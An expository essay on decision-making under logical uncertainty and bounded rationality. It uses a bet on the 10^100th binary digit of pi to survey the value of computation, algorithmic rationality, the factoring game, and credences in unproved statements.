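# Bounded rationality when the best choice depends on an intractable computation

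## A bet on a digit of pi that nobody can compute

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options when it does not know what each will bring. Its standard form, which statisticians and economists developed in the mid-twentieth century, describes an agent with unlimited powers of calculation. Bounded rationality, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, covers people, firms and computer programs that have to act before they have finished working things out. One branch deals with choices that depend on a mathematical fact the agent cannot work out in time, even though logic already settles it and no observation is missing.

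*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simple bet. The agent has two options. Option one pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. Option two pays 0.6. It is the safe option, meaning that the agent knows its payoff in advance.

The natural answer is to take the 0.6, because nobody has computed the digit and it seems as likely to be 0 as 1, which makes a claim on it look worth about 0.5. Yuan (2016) similarly observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that anyone who has to name the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi will give each of the ten candidates a chance of about one in ten. Standard decision theory, however, rules out this reasoning.

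### Why the theory leads back to computing the digit

The theory's central rule is to maximize expected utility. The agent assigns each possible state of the world a probability, called its credence. For each option, it multiplies the payoff in every state by the credence in that state and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the largest sum. If p is the agent's credence that the digit is 1, betting on 1 is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and the safe option is worth 0.6. So the agent should bet on 1 if p is above 0.6 and play safe if p is below 0.6.

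If the bet were on a fair coin instead of the digit and paid 1 on heads, p would be 0.5 and the agent would play safe. The two bets have the same payoffs, but the theory allows a different set of credences for each.

Credences must obey the axioms of probability, which require credence 1 in every logical truth and equal credence in equivalent statements. Yuan applies these requirements to the statement that the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is 1. A finite calculation decides whether the statement is true, so the axioms of arithmetic prove either it or its negation. Given the axioms of arithmetic, whatever they prove is equivalent to a logical truth and must have credence 1, and whatever they refute must have credence 0. A credence of one half that the digit is 1 therefore violates the probability axioms just as a credence of 1.3 would. This demand is called logical omniscience, the assumption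 that an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows.

So p is either 1 or 0. As Oesterheld and colleagues write, the only advice the agent can get from the theory is to calculate the digit, then take option one if it is 1 and the 0.6 otherwise.

Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the theory its best-known axioms, recognized this difficulty in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), where he imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could fix the theory by including the cost of thinking. He was inclined to think the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

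Agreement with an ideal agent's choices cannot explain why playing safe is the better policy, though a defender of the theory might answer that it sets an ideal which a limited agent should approach as closely as it can. Suppose the agent meets the bet many times, with a fresh remote digit each time, and half of the digits turn out to be 1. A logically omniscient agent bets on the digit when it is 1 and takes the safe 0.6 when it is 0, so it averages 0.8. Always playing safe and always betting on the digit each match the omniscient agent's choices in half of the rounds, but playing safe averages 0.6 and betting averages 0.5. Average payoffs do separate the two policies, but to use that comparison in advance, the agent must expect 1s about half of the time, and logical omniscience rules out that kind of expectation.

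### What anyone knows about the digit

The bet would lose its interest if some trick produced the digit cheaply, and there is a trick, up to a point. In 1997 David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published a formula for pi that allows a calculation to jump straight to a chosen position:

π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], with k running over 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Multiplying the sum by 16ⁿ moves the first n base-16 digits after the point to its left, so the next digit, the one we want, leads the fractional part. Because only the fractional part matters, the calculation can replace each large power of 16 with its remainder on division by the denominator beneath it. Repeated squaring finds that remainder in roughly log n multiplications. The terms beyond k = n shrink so fast that only a few are needed. For n = 1, the fractional part is 0.26548. Multiplying it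 by 16 gives 4.2477, so the second base-16 digit of pi after the point is 4, which is 0100 in binary.

The method saves memory because it stores none of the earlier digits, but it still has to run through about n terms. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit is at base-16 position 2.5 × 10⁹⁹. Each term has four fractions, so reaching that position means computing about 10¹⁰⁰ remainders. In practice, digit extraction serves as a check on other methods. Yee and Kondo's record run of 2013, described in *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, took 94 days and 60 TiB of disk, and a check with a variant of the formula took 46 hours.

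The current record for computing pi is 314 trillion decimal digits. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the technology site StorageReview and the chip maker Micron set it after nearly 110 days of constant computation on a single server, beating the April 2025 record of 300 trillion. The new record is equivalent to about 1.04 × 10¹⁵ binary digits, so the server produced some 110 million binary digits per second. At that speed, reaching position 10¹⁰⁰ would take 9 × 10⁹¹ seconds, or about 3 × 10⁸⁴ years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A machine a trillion times faster would still need 3 × 10⁷² years, and even that is an underestimate, because the work per digit slowly increases as the run gets longer. Storage, which Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits* describes as a main focus of current record attempts,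 would run out much earlier, because 10¹⁰⁰ digits outnumber the atoms in the observable universe by about 10²⁰ to one.

An agent that cannot compute the digit could still benefit from a fast program that guesses it well enough. If the program predicted remote digits correctly 70 per cent of the time, option one would be worth 0.7 whenever the program output a 1, and the agent should take it. A program with 55 per cent accuracy would change nothing, since 0.55 is still below the safe option's 0.6. Nobody has published a program that is accurate enough. Oesterheld and colleagues report that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. The case for the safe option therefore depends on remote digits of pi being unpredictable by any computation the agent can run.

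Mathematicians have not even proved the weaker claim that each digit of pi turns up equally often. A number is normal in base b if every block of k digits occurs with limiting frequency 1/bᵏ. In binary, for example, half of the digits are 1s and a quarter of the adjacent pairs are 11. Émile Borel proved in 1909 that almost all real numbers are normal. *Can π generate itself?* (Razeto and Rossi, 2026) notes that no proof is known for pi, and *Abelian-normal decimal expansions* (2026) lists the question among the major open problems about such numbers.

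The evidence that pi's digits behave like random ones is good, but it covers only the digits computed so far. Razeto and Rossi cut the 314 trillion known decimal digits into blocks, read each block as a point in a square, and counted how many points fell inside a quarter circle. If the digits behave like random ones, the count gives an estimate of pi. The estimate was 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035, so it was 1.4 standard errors from the true value. They also tallied seven-digit blocks in each of the 628 files that hold the digits and found no bias.

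These tests help someone facing the bet less than one might hope. They cover decimal digits, while the bet concerns a binary one, and normality in base ten does not in general imply normality in base two. A more serious problem is that a normal number can still be predictable. In 1933 David Champernowne showed that the number 0.123456789101112…, which strings the whole numbers together, is normal in base ten. It would pass a long-run count of blocks, yet even its remote digits can be worked out in a few minutes with pencil and paper. For example, the numbers with up to 98 digits fill about the first 9.79 × 10⁹⁹ places, so dividing the number of remaining places by 99 locates the 99-digit number that contains the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, which is 4. If pi has a comparable shortcut, frequency counts could easily miss it. The belief that it has none rests largely on the failure of many capable people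 to find one.

### Routes, ciphers and Bayes' rule

Computer scientists can describe how widespread the difficulty is with a notation for running times. A program runs in O(g(n)) time if, once the problem size n is large enough, its number of steps stays below a fixed multiple of g(n). The notation leaves out that multiple, which depends on the machine and the programmer, and keeps the rate of growth. The algorithm behind the record runs takes O(n(log n)³) steps for n digits of pi, according to the mathematics site The Aperiodical. Doubling the number of digits from 314 trillion would multiply that bound by about 2.13.

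A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of its input, and theorists use this as a rough line between feasible and infeasible computations. The position 10¹⁰⁰ is only 333 binary digits long, so a program whose running time was the cube of that length would finish in 37 million steps. Digit extraction takes about as many steps as the position itself, 10¹⁰⁰, which is far too many for polynomial time.

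Many ordinary choices resemble the bet on pi. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of stops. With 72 stops there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible trips. Good software can often prove a route optimal for much longer lists without checking every trip, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every map. Suppose a haulier must choose between a certain fee and a contract that pays only if a round trip under 2,000 kilometres exists. The map determines whether the contract pays, but the haulier, like the agent betting on pi, may be unable to compute the answer.

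Ciphers make the assumption of logical omniscience look even stranger. If a cipher has a secret key of 128 binary digits, a short sample of text and its encrypted form normally fit only one key, so the key follows logically from what an eavesdropper has seen. A logically omniscient eavesdropper would already know it, but a real one faces 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates. The cipher is useful only because real eavesdroppers are not logically omniscient. Whether to trust it also depends on whether a much faster attack exists, a mathematical question that the buyer must judge without a proof.

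In these examples, the hard computation is part of the world the agent faces. It can also be part of Bayes' rule, the procedure that the theory prescribes for learning from evidence. Under this rule, the agent multiplies its prior credence in each state by the likelihood, which is the chance of the observed evidence in that state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies an agent with a small, fixed set of states and actions, a known prior and known payoffs. The agent sees a signal and has a complete description of the process that generates it, in the form of a circuit that takes the state and some random bits and outputs the signal. The agent isn't given the likelihoods, so it has to compute them from this description.

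Liu proves that no polynomial-time method can make the exactly optimal choice for every circuit and signal, unless one action is best in every state and the agent can therefore ignore the signal. The proof assumes that P ≠ PP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that programs can answer in polynomial time, and PP contains questions such as whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

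The construction in the proof fits the bet if a hidden fair coin replaces the digit. The agent should switch between the safe option and the coin when its credence in heads passes 0.6. For any circuit φ, let z be the fraction of inputs on which it outputs 1. A signalling process runs φ on random bits. If φ outputs 0, the process rings a bell with probability 0.5, regardless of the coin. If φ outputs 1, it rings the bell with probability 0.7 on heads and 0.3 on tails. By Bayes' rule, an agent that hears the bell should have credence 0.5 + 0.2z in heads, which exceeds 0.6 exactly when z exceeds one half. To choose correctly, the agent therefore has to determine whether φ outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, and a circuit with 333 input bits has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. The example has only two signals (bell or silence), two states and two actions, so the difficulty does not come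 from the number of any of these.

Settling for an approximately optimal choice helps less than one would expect. Always playing safe secures at least 60 per cent of the best achievable payoff here, since 0.6 is the most the agent could have on tails and 1 the most on heads. Liu's second theorem covers guarantees that must hold after every possible signal. If P ≠ NP, the better-known relative of the assumption above, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed share higher than the agent gets from the best constant action. (The model takes payoffs to be positive, so a losing bet should pay some token amount. The 60 per cent stays the same.)

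These worst-case results show that no single fast method works for all signalling processes, though many particular processes may be easy. Liu also gives a method for agents with weaker demands. If the number of possible signals has a known polynomial bound, and the agent wants only good average performance with high probability, it can run the process many times, record which states produced which signals, and act on the tallies. It will make mistakes on rare signals and near-ties, but rare signals hardly affect the average, and the wrong choice in a near-tie is almost as good as the right one. The betting agent can't do this, because there is only one 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and nothing to sample.

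### Programs under a time limit

A theory for limited agents needs some standard other than omniscience. Oesterheld and colleagues think that no theory can give the right odds on a single unproved statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture. They ask instead how an agent should learn over a long series of decisions, and they measure it against rival programs, which they call hypotheses. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. One hypothesis might always recommend the safe option and promise 0.6, while another might always recommend the bet on the digit and promise 0.5. The hypothesis class is the set of programs the agent must take into account. It could contain all programs of up to 8 megabytes, or every three-layer neural network. Most often it contains the efficiently computable programs, meaning those that run in O(g(t)) time, where t is the round number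 and g is a non-decreasing function.

Suppose that round t offers a bet on the digit of pi at position 2ᵗ, and let g(t) be t². Extracting the digit takes at least about 2ᵗ steps. In round 10 that is 1,024 steps against a limit of 100, and in round 20 it is 1,048,576 against 400. The fixed multiple in the notation only delays the round in which a program falls behind. A program with a budget of 1,000t² steps keeps up through round 18 and falls behind permanently in round 19. By round 333, the digit's position is past 10¹⁰⁰.

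No single bound of the form O(g(t)) covers all of polynomial time, because for any power of t chosen as g, the next power up is still polynomial but exceeds the bound. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this restriction to keep the notation simple, and their results extend to wider classes.

A time limit also helps explain why a digit of pi seems "like" a coin toss. A sequence is pseudorandom if a rule determines it but no program within a given computing budget can predict it better than chance. Formal definitions differ in which tests the sequence must pass. Whether a sequence is pseudorandom always depends on the budget. As far as anyone knows, the digits of pi at positions 2ᵗ are pseudorandom for programs allowed t² steps in round t, but they are not for programs allowed 4ᵗ steps, which is soon more than enough to compute each digit. If an agent had to do as well as every program, with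 no time limit, it would have to match one that always computes the digit correctly, and so would again face the demand that Savage found wasteful.

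## Deciding whether to compute at all

An agent that always computes the digit makes the right choice in every round, but the computation may use resources worth more than the choice. The simplest fix is to treat computing as one more option and subtract the value of those resources from its payoff. The agent can then take the safe option, bet on the digit without computing it, or compute the digit and then choose.

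Let x be the payoff of the safe option, somewhere between 0 and 1, and suppose the agent has credence one half that the digit is 1, leaving aside where that number comes from. If it chooses blind, it can expect the larger of 1/2 and x. If it computes first, it expects to find a 1 half of the time, in which case it bets and gets 1. The other half of the time it finds a 0 and takes x. On average it gets (1 + x)/2. The difference is the value of computation, the expected gain from computing before choosing, with the cost of computing not yet subtracted:

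value of computation = (1 + x)/2 − max(1/2, x)

For a safe option of x = 0.6, the value of computing is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the agent should compute only if computing costs less than 0.2. The value peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5 and the agent has no reason to prefer either option. It falls to 0.05 when x is 0.9, because the digit will change the agent's choice half of the time but each change gains only 0.1.

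For an agent with credence p in a 1, the formula becomes p + (1 − p)x − max(p, x), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. Computing is therefore worthless to a logically omniscient agent, which already has the answer. Standard theory assumes such an agent, so it cannot express a reason to compute. Computing can have value only for an agent with logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what a fully specified computation or proof would yield.

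The agent should not compute the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, because the expected gain is a fifth of the prize, and no prize is large enough for that to cover 3 × 10⁸⁴ years of server time. Computing an earlier digit can be worthwhile. An ordinary laptop finds the millionth binary digit of pi within seconds, so if the prize is $100 and the safe option is $60, an agent that doesn't compute the digit gives up an expected $20.

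### Computations that only shift the odds

A computation can be useful without settling the question. One example is the imagined program that guesses the digit with 70 per cent accuracy, assuming it is equally accurate whichever value the digit has. Half of the time it outputs a 1, and the agent bets with a credence of 0.7. Otherwise the agent's credence drops to 0.3 and it takes the safe 0.6. The agent's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65, so running the program is worth 0.05, a quarter of the value of the full computation. The program with 55 per cent accuracy has no value, even if running it uses no resources, because it never changes the agent's choice.

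In general, the value of a computation is the value of the agent's best option afterward, averaged over the computation's possible results, minus the value of its best option now. Decision analysts value outside information, such as a geological survey, the same way. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) traces the method to Howard's theory of information value and applies it to information that an agent produces by thinking.

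### Choosing computations one at a time

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good named this standard "type II" rationality. According to Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, he defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" and called perfect rationality "type I". One of his examples was a chess program. On their reading, a type II rational program with a time limit for each move examines whichever positions will lead it to the best move it could reach within the limit.

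Good's definition leaves open how an agent should find the right deliberation. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule in 1991 that picks computations one at a time. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets it out, the agent considers each computation it could run next and estimates how much better its final choice will be if it runs that one and then continues optimally. It subtracts the cost of all the computing involved and runs the computation with the highest remainder. When no remainder is positive, it stops and acts. (Russell and Wefald use "value of computation" for the remainder, after subtracting the cost.)

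Working out how to continue optimally takes the most computation, because the agent has to consider every series of computations that might follow. Programmers often use a one-step approximation instead, in which the agent evaluates each computation as if it would have to act immediately afterwards. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) calls this the meta-myopic assumption.

This can go wrong even in a small example. Suppose the safe option pays 0.6 and the agent can run two tests of the digit. Each test costs 0.005 and is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. After one test, the agent's credence in a 1 will be 0.6 or 0.4. Even at 0.6, the bet is worth only as much as the safe option, so a one-step agent sees no gain from testing and takes the safe option.

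An agent that looks two steps ahead runs the first test and, if it indicates a 1, runs the second. If both indicate a 1, its credence rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, and it bets. This happens in 26 per cent of rounds and gains about 0.092 each time, so the plan is worth 0.024 per round before the cost of testing. The agent always runs the first test but runs the second only half of the time, so its average cost is 0.0075. The one-step agent misses a net gain of 0.0165 per round.

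The approximation does worse with a calculation that gives no hint of its result until the end. The first half of such a calculation leaves the agent's credence at one half, so a one-step agent never starts, even if the whole calculation has a value of 0.2 and a computing penalty of 0.01. A programmer can avoid this by treating the whole calculation as one step, but has to know which steps to bundle. By its own estimates, the agent never stops too late, because it continues only when one more computation followed by stopping beats stopping now, and in that case stopping now cannot be best.

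A crude rule for deciding when to compute can be better than no rule. Suppose that computing the digit reduces the payoff by 0.1 in half of the rounds and by 0.3 in the others, and that the agent sees the deduction before deciding. If the safe option is worth 0.6, always computing averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as never computing. An agent that computes only when the deduction is 0.1 averages 0.65. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* reports a similar advantage in approximate planning, where one-step methods outperformed planners that did not weigh their computations.

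Engineers still use the idea. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) describes a system that operates graphical interfaces. The paper cites Russell and Wefald's weighing of benefit against cost as a rationale for deciding when the system should reason, call tools, gather evidence or check results. Separate execution rules implement these decisions.

### Choosing a program and paying for its running time

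In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) have the agent choose a whole program instead of choosing computations one at a time. They model the program as a Turing machine that reads an input and outputs an action. The agent's utility depends on the action and on the program's complexity, which may be measured by running time, memory use or code length.

In their opening example, an agent receives a random odd number with n binary digits and has to decide whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and the agent can also play safe and take $1. If computing is free, the agent should work out the answer however long the number is. But a correct answer pays only $1 more than playing safe, so the agent shouldn't run a test that costs more than $1.

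The numerical version uses odd numbers between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. A program that takes 2 or more units of time has 2 subtracted from its payoff. Giving a fixed answer takes 1 unit of time, while any real test takes more than 2. The best program always plays safe, for a payoff of 1. Testing the number earns 2 for a correct answer but loses 2 for the time, leaving 0. Always answering "composite" loses roughly 27 on average, because about one in 35 of these numbers is prime.

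Halpern and Pass expect most people to play safe once n is large, but if the number is chosen at random, playing safe eventually becomes worse than answering "composite" without computing anything. If p is the chance that the number is prime, the blind answer is worth 2 − 1002p dollars on average, which beats the safe dollar when p is below 1/1002. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and p falls below this threshold at about 2,900 binary digits. Keeping the problem hard therefore requires choosing primes and composites about equally often.

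Penalizing running time does not remove logical omniscience if the agent is still supposed to know which program is best. Suppose an agent must decide whether a number is prime, and chooses its program after seeing the number. One of two trivial programs, "always answer prime" and "always answer composite", is then certain to be correct, and it takes a single step. The bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi has the same form, because there is only one such digit. The best program outputs "bet" or "play safe" without computing the digit.

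Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, deal with this by letting the agent give positive probability to states that mathematics rules out, such as one in which a composite number is prime. Philosophers call these impossible possible worlds. The agent can also be unsure what a program will output and how long it will run. With a fixed input, the expected utility of a program M is

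Σ Pr(s) × u(s, output of M in s, complexity of M in s),

where the sum runs over the states s. In the bet on pi, the agent gives half of its credence to states in which the digit is 1. "Bet" then scores 0.5, "play safe" scores 0.6, and "compute, then choose" scores 0.8 minus the cost, which is the earlier rule again. How much computing is worth also depends heavily on the stakes. In this paper's version of the prime game, a correct answer pays $1,000, a wrong one costs $1,000 and passing pays $1. An agent with credence one half should pay up to $999 for a reliable test, against $1 in the other version.

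The model can also be used to price information that only makes a computation easier. Suppose a safe holds a secret worth $1,000,000, its combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time for 2²⁰ attempts, about a million. The agent's chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so its expected gain is about 95 cents. If it learns the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is sure to succeed. Those 20 digits are therefore worth almost $1,000,000 to this agent, even though they are worthless by the usual measure because they give no evidence about the secret itself.

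Halpern and Pass concede that this flexibility lets one make any computable strategy come out best by assigning high enough costs to the alternatives. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because switching takes effort. That is plausible, but the strength of such an explanation depends on having evidence for the cost that is independent of the behaviour being explained.

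### The factoring game

Payoffs can also shrink while the agent computes, rather than having a penalty for computation subtracted from them. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) multiply a payoff by (1 − δ)ᵗ if the agent takes t steps to act. A discount rate δ of 10⁻¹² roughly describes an agent whose payoffs lose half their value every second and whose computer performs a trillion operations per second. At that rate, computing the digit in the bet on pi is worthwhile if 0.8 × (1 − δ)ᵗ exceeds 0.6, so the agent should try only if it can finish within about 290 billion steps.

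Fortnow and Santhanam use discounting to resolve a puzzle about two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. In ordinary game theory, Bob always wins because he has unlimited time to find the factors. In practice, we would expect Alice to win by sending a long number that nobody knows how to factor.

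With discounting, Bob's payoff shrinks by a fraction δ with each step of computation. He can give up at once and get 1, or factor the number in t steps and get 2(1 − δ)ᵗ, which is better only if t is less than about 0.69/δ. Alice's payoff shrinks too, at a rate ε. Fortnow and Santhanam give Bob the more powerful computer by setting δ = εᶜ, with c greater than 1. If ε is 10⁻⁶ and c is 2, for example, Alice can write down a number with tens of thousands of binary digits and lose only a small part of her payoff, while Bob can spend up to about 690 billion steps factoring it and still do better than by giving up.

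The theorems describe the limit as both rates approach zero, which corresponds to computers getting ever faster. A pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player can gain, in this limit, by switching to another fixed program.

- Suppose that for every source of numbers Alice can sample quickly, some polynomial-time program factors nearly all of them. Then, if c is large enough, Bob gets 2 and Alice gets 1 in every equilibrium.
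- Suppose instead that Alice can quickly sample numbers on which the success rate of every polynomial-time program falls towards zero. Then there is an equilibrium in which Alice gets 2. She sends such a number, and Bob gives up immediately.

Alice's win depends on factoring being hard in this sense, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Even if factoring is hard, the game has another equilibrium, in which Alice sends the number 2 and Bob uses a slow method that can factor any number. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice, who moves first, will steer the game towards the outcome she prefers. That seems reasonable, but their definition of equilibrium doesn't include this assumption, and they leave it to others to add it.

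Another weakness, similar to the trivial programs in the prime game, is that the result requires Bob's program to stay the same as the discount rates change. If he can pick a new program for each pair of rates, he can use one with a built-in table of factors for every number Alice could send without losing too much to discounting. Looking up the answer is quick, so Bob wins again however hard factoring is. For ε = 10⁻⁶ the table would need something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, far too many to store, but the model penalizes only time, so the table's size doesn't matter.

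### Thinking about how long to think

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they do not count the computing an agent needs to find out which program is best. An old objection applies here. If an agent fails to choose the best action because finding it takes too much computing, there is little reason to suppose that it can choose the best way of deciding. Finding that also takes computing, and so does deciding how long to look for it, which leads to a regress with no obvious end.

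Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers a choice between $100 and a payment that is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent doesn't know whether the number is prime, but it has the further option of computing the answer. It may also not know how long that would take or whether its calculator can handle the computation, so it might first buy a book of algorithms. Each new option brings further uncertainty, which the agent could also try to reduce.

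Lipman replies by continuing the regress. He starts with the basic actions, adds every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about them, then the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, then every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, and so on. An infinite sequence of levels is not always enough, because some procedures draw on computations from every level and so appear at none of them. Lipman proves that if the construction continues through the transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to count beyond infinity, it reaches a point where nothing new appears. He assumes a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about in one computation. The final set contains every way the agent could improve its view of its options, along with its uncertainty about each. The agent then only has to choose what looks best to it, and Lipman sees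 no inconsistency in assuming that it does.

This partly answers Savage, who suspected that a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking would end in paradox. But it helps the economist who models the agent, and who carries out the construction, much more than it helps the agent. Someone wondering whether to spend another hour on the 500-digit number learns only that they should do what seems best. The proof shows that the final set exists but not how to build it, and it takes the agent's impressions of its options as given. Lipman is clear about both limits.

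Russell and Subramanian's answer is more practical. They agree that choosing the ideal deliberation is often harder than the original decision, and they have the agent's designer choose a program for a lifetime of decisions. The designer of the betting agent can build in the rule "if the safe option pays at least 0.5, compute when the cost is below (1 − x)/2". Applying it takes a subtraction, a division and a comparison. In the earlier example with two prices, the rule earned 0.05 more per round than either always computing or never computing. If working out the rule took the designer effort equivalent to 10 units of payoff, the gains would cover it after 200 rounds.

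The designer still has to decide how long to spend on the design, so the regress moves to the design stage. When one design serves thousands of decisions, a rough judgement about when to stop designing does little damage. But the objection still mostly holds for a single unfamiliar bet, because nobody has done the work in advance.

### How long people keep searching

People face the same problem without a designer, and *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016) measured how they handle it. The task was the knapsack problem: given items with values and weights, find the most valuable selection that stays within a weight limit. No known method solves every case in polynomial time. Twenty volunteers tried eight puzzles twice each, 320 attempts in all, on a screen that added up the values and weights. They had four minutes per attempt and could submit earlier. Each attempt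 paid between $0 and $4, depending on how close the selection came to the best possible value.

Participants found the best selection in 37.4 per cent of attempts at the knapsack puzzles, but their selections averaged 97.4 per cent of the best value. Filling the knapsack at random would have averaged 85.3 per cent. Participants succeeded less often on puzzles that need more exhaustive search before one can complete the solution by taking items in order of value per unit of weight.

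An agent that weighs gain against cost should stop searching once the expected gain from continuing no longer covers the effort. On average, the participants' gains soon fell to zero, yet they kept searching well beyond that point and submitted after 172 seconds. Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that this violates a basic principle of economics. They reject the explanation that people had very high targets, since such people would have used the full four minutes, and almost nobody did.

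The data do not fully support this conclusion. Murawski and Bossaerts measured the gains that further search produced, but the theory concerns the gains a person expects. Someone who cannot tell whether a selection is the best has a reason to keep looking, and the participants apparently could not tell, since 31.2 per cent of those who solved a puzzle at the first attempt failed at the second. Selections were also already at 97 per cent of the best value, so further search could add only about ten cents per attempt on average. But participants were not allowed to do anything else with the time, so they may have given up even less by continuing to search.

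## Probabilities for statements not yet proved or computed

The formulas for the value of computation assumed, without justification, a credence of one half that the digit is 1. The probability axioms allow only 0 or 1. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) show how odd this is using the rule that a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is in fact 1, it is 1 in every possible case, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 1, and the agent must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem to a 1950 book by I. J. Good.

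So the agent can work out that one half is the wrong credence without being able to work out the right one. It could choose a credence of 0 or 1 at random. That would satisfy the axioms about half the time, but its credences would be less accurate. Forecasters often score a credence by its squared distance from the truth, where 1 is true and 0 is false. A credence of one half always scores 0.25, while a random guess scores either 0 or 1 and averages 0.5, which is worse.

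### Coherence for people who have not finished thinking

The usual defence of the axioms is a betting argument that the statistician Bruno de Finetti made famous in the 1930s. An agent with credence one half should regard 50 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 1, and be willing to buy or sell at that price. If the digit is 0, a bookmaker who has computed it can sell the agent as many tickets as the agent will buy and profit in every logically possible case. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. An agent is coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against it, which requires its prices to obey the probability axioms.

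The bookmaker in this story has to know the digit, which the agent does not. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking used this point to weaken the coherence requirement in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible for a particular person, where a case stays possible until the person knows, by having worked it out, that it is ruled out. Someone can know that 1 + 1 is even, and know how to count, and still not know whether a long row of ones adds up to an even number, because they haven't counted them. Coherence then requires only that the person avoid bets that lose in every case still possible for them.

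This change allows the agent a credence of one half in each value of the digit. But the agent knows that the digit is 0 or 1 and not both, so its two credences must still add up to 1. If it would pay 50 cents for a ticket on 0 and 60 cents for a ticket on 1, a bookmaker can sell it both for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1, and the agent knows enough to foresee the 10-cent loss.

But credences of 0.9 and 0.1 also add up to 1, and an agent with credence 0.9 in a 1 would turn down the safe 0.6 and bet. Hacking's conditions give no reason to prefer one half. They also barely constrain an agent who never works anything out. And they don't specify how credences should change as an agent thinks. Bayes' rule covers new observations, but an agent halfway through a calculation has observed nothing new about the outside world.

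The philosopher Daniel Garber later worked out how to relax logical omniscience while keeping coherence. He wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, so they already had credence 1 in it, and under Bayes' rule a statement with credence 1 cannot raise the credence of anything else. The new discovery was that the theory implies the anomaly. Garber lets the agent treat "the theory implies the anomaly" as a sentence whose inner structure it ignores, so the agent can have an intermediate credence in the sentence and later learn that it is true. An agent could treat "the digit is 1" the same way. Its credence would then obey all the rules of probability that the agent can apply, but those rules would again allow either 0.5 or 0.9.

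### Whether these numbers are probabilities at all

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane argue that a number expressing doubt about a mathematical statement differs in kind from a personal probability. De Finetti's test for coherence compares gains and losses state by state. A coin lands heads in some states and tails in others, so buying a bet on heads for 50 cents gains money in some states and loses it in others. A given digit of pi is the same in every state, so a bet on it has a constant payoff, and 50 cents is the wrong price. Relabelling the statement or considering fewer statements doesn't make the payoff vary. They prefer to treat such a price as incoherent and ask how incoherent it is, which one can measure by the sure loss relative to the stakes.

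The digit differs from a coin toss because thinking alone could settle the digit but not how the coin landed, and nobody can be sure of beating a fair price on the coin by using a faster computer. Bayes' rule is also hard to apply to the digit. The earlier calculation, for a program that guesses the digit with 70 per cent accuracy, used the probability of an output of 1 if the digit is 1 and the probability of the same output if the digit is 0. One of those conditions is mathematically impossible, and ordinary probability theory does not define probabilities conditional on an impossibility.

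Measuring the incoherence doesn't help an agent choose, however, because the measurement depends on the digit. A price of 90 cents on a 1 carries a sure loss of 10 cents a ticket if the digit is 1 and 90 cents if it is 0. The agent would have to compute the digit to find out which, and then it would no longer need the price. Yet an agent that reasons with the supposedly undefined likelihoods and runs the guessing program averages 0.65 per round before costs over many digits, as calculated, provided that the program really is right 70 per cent of the time. So the argument shows that coherence across possible states can't justify the number, but not that the number is useless for comparing a bet with a safe option. The number needs another justification, and the natural candidate is how well numbers like it do over a long run of similar questions.

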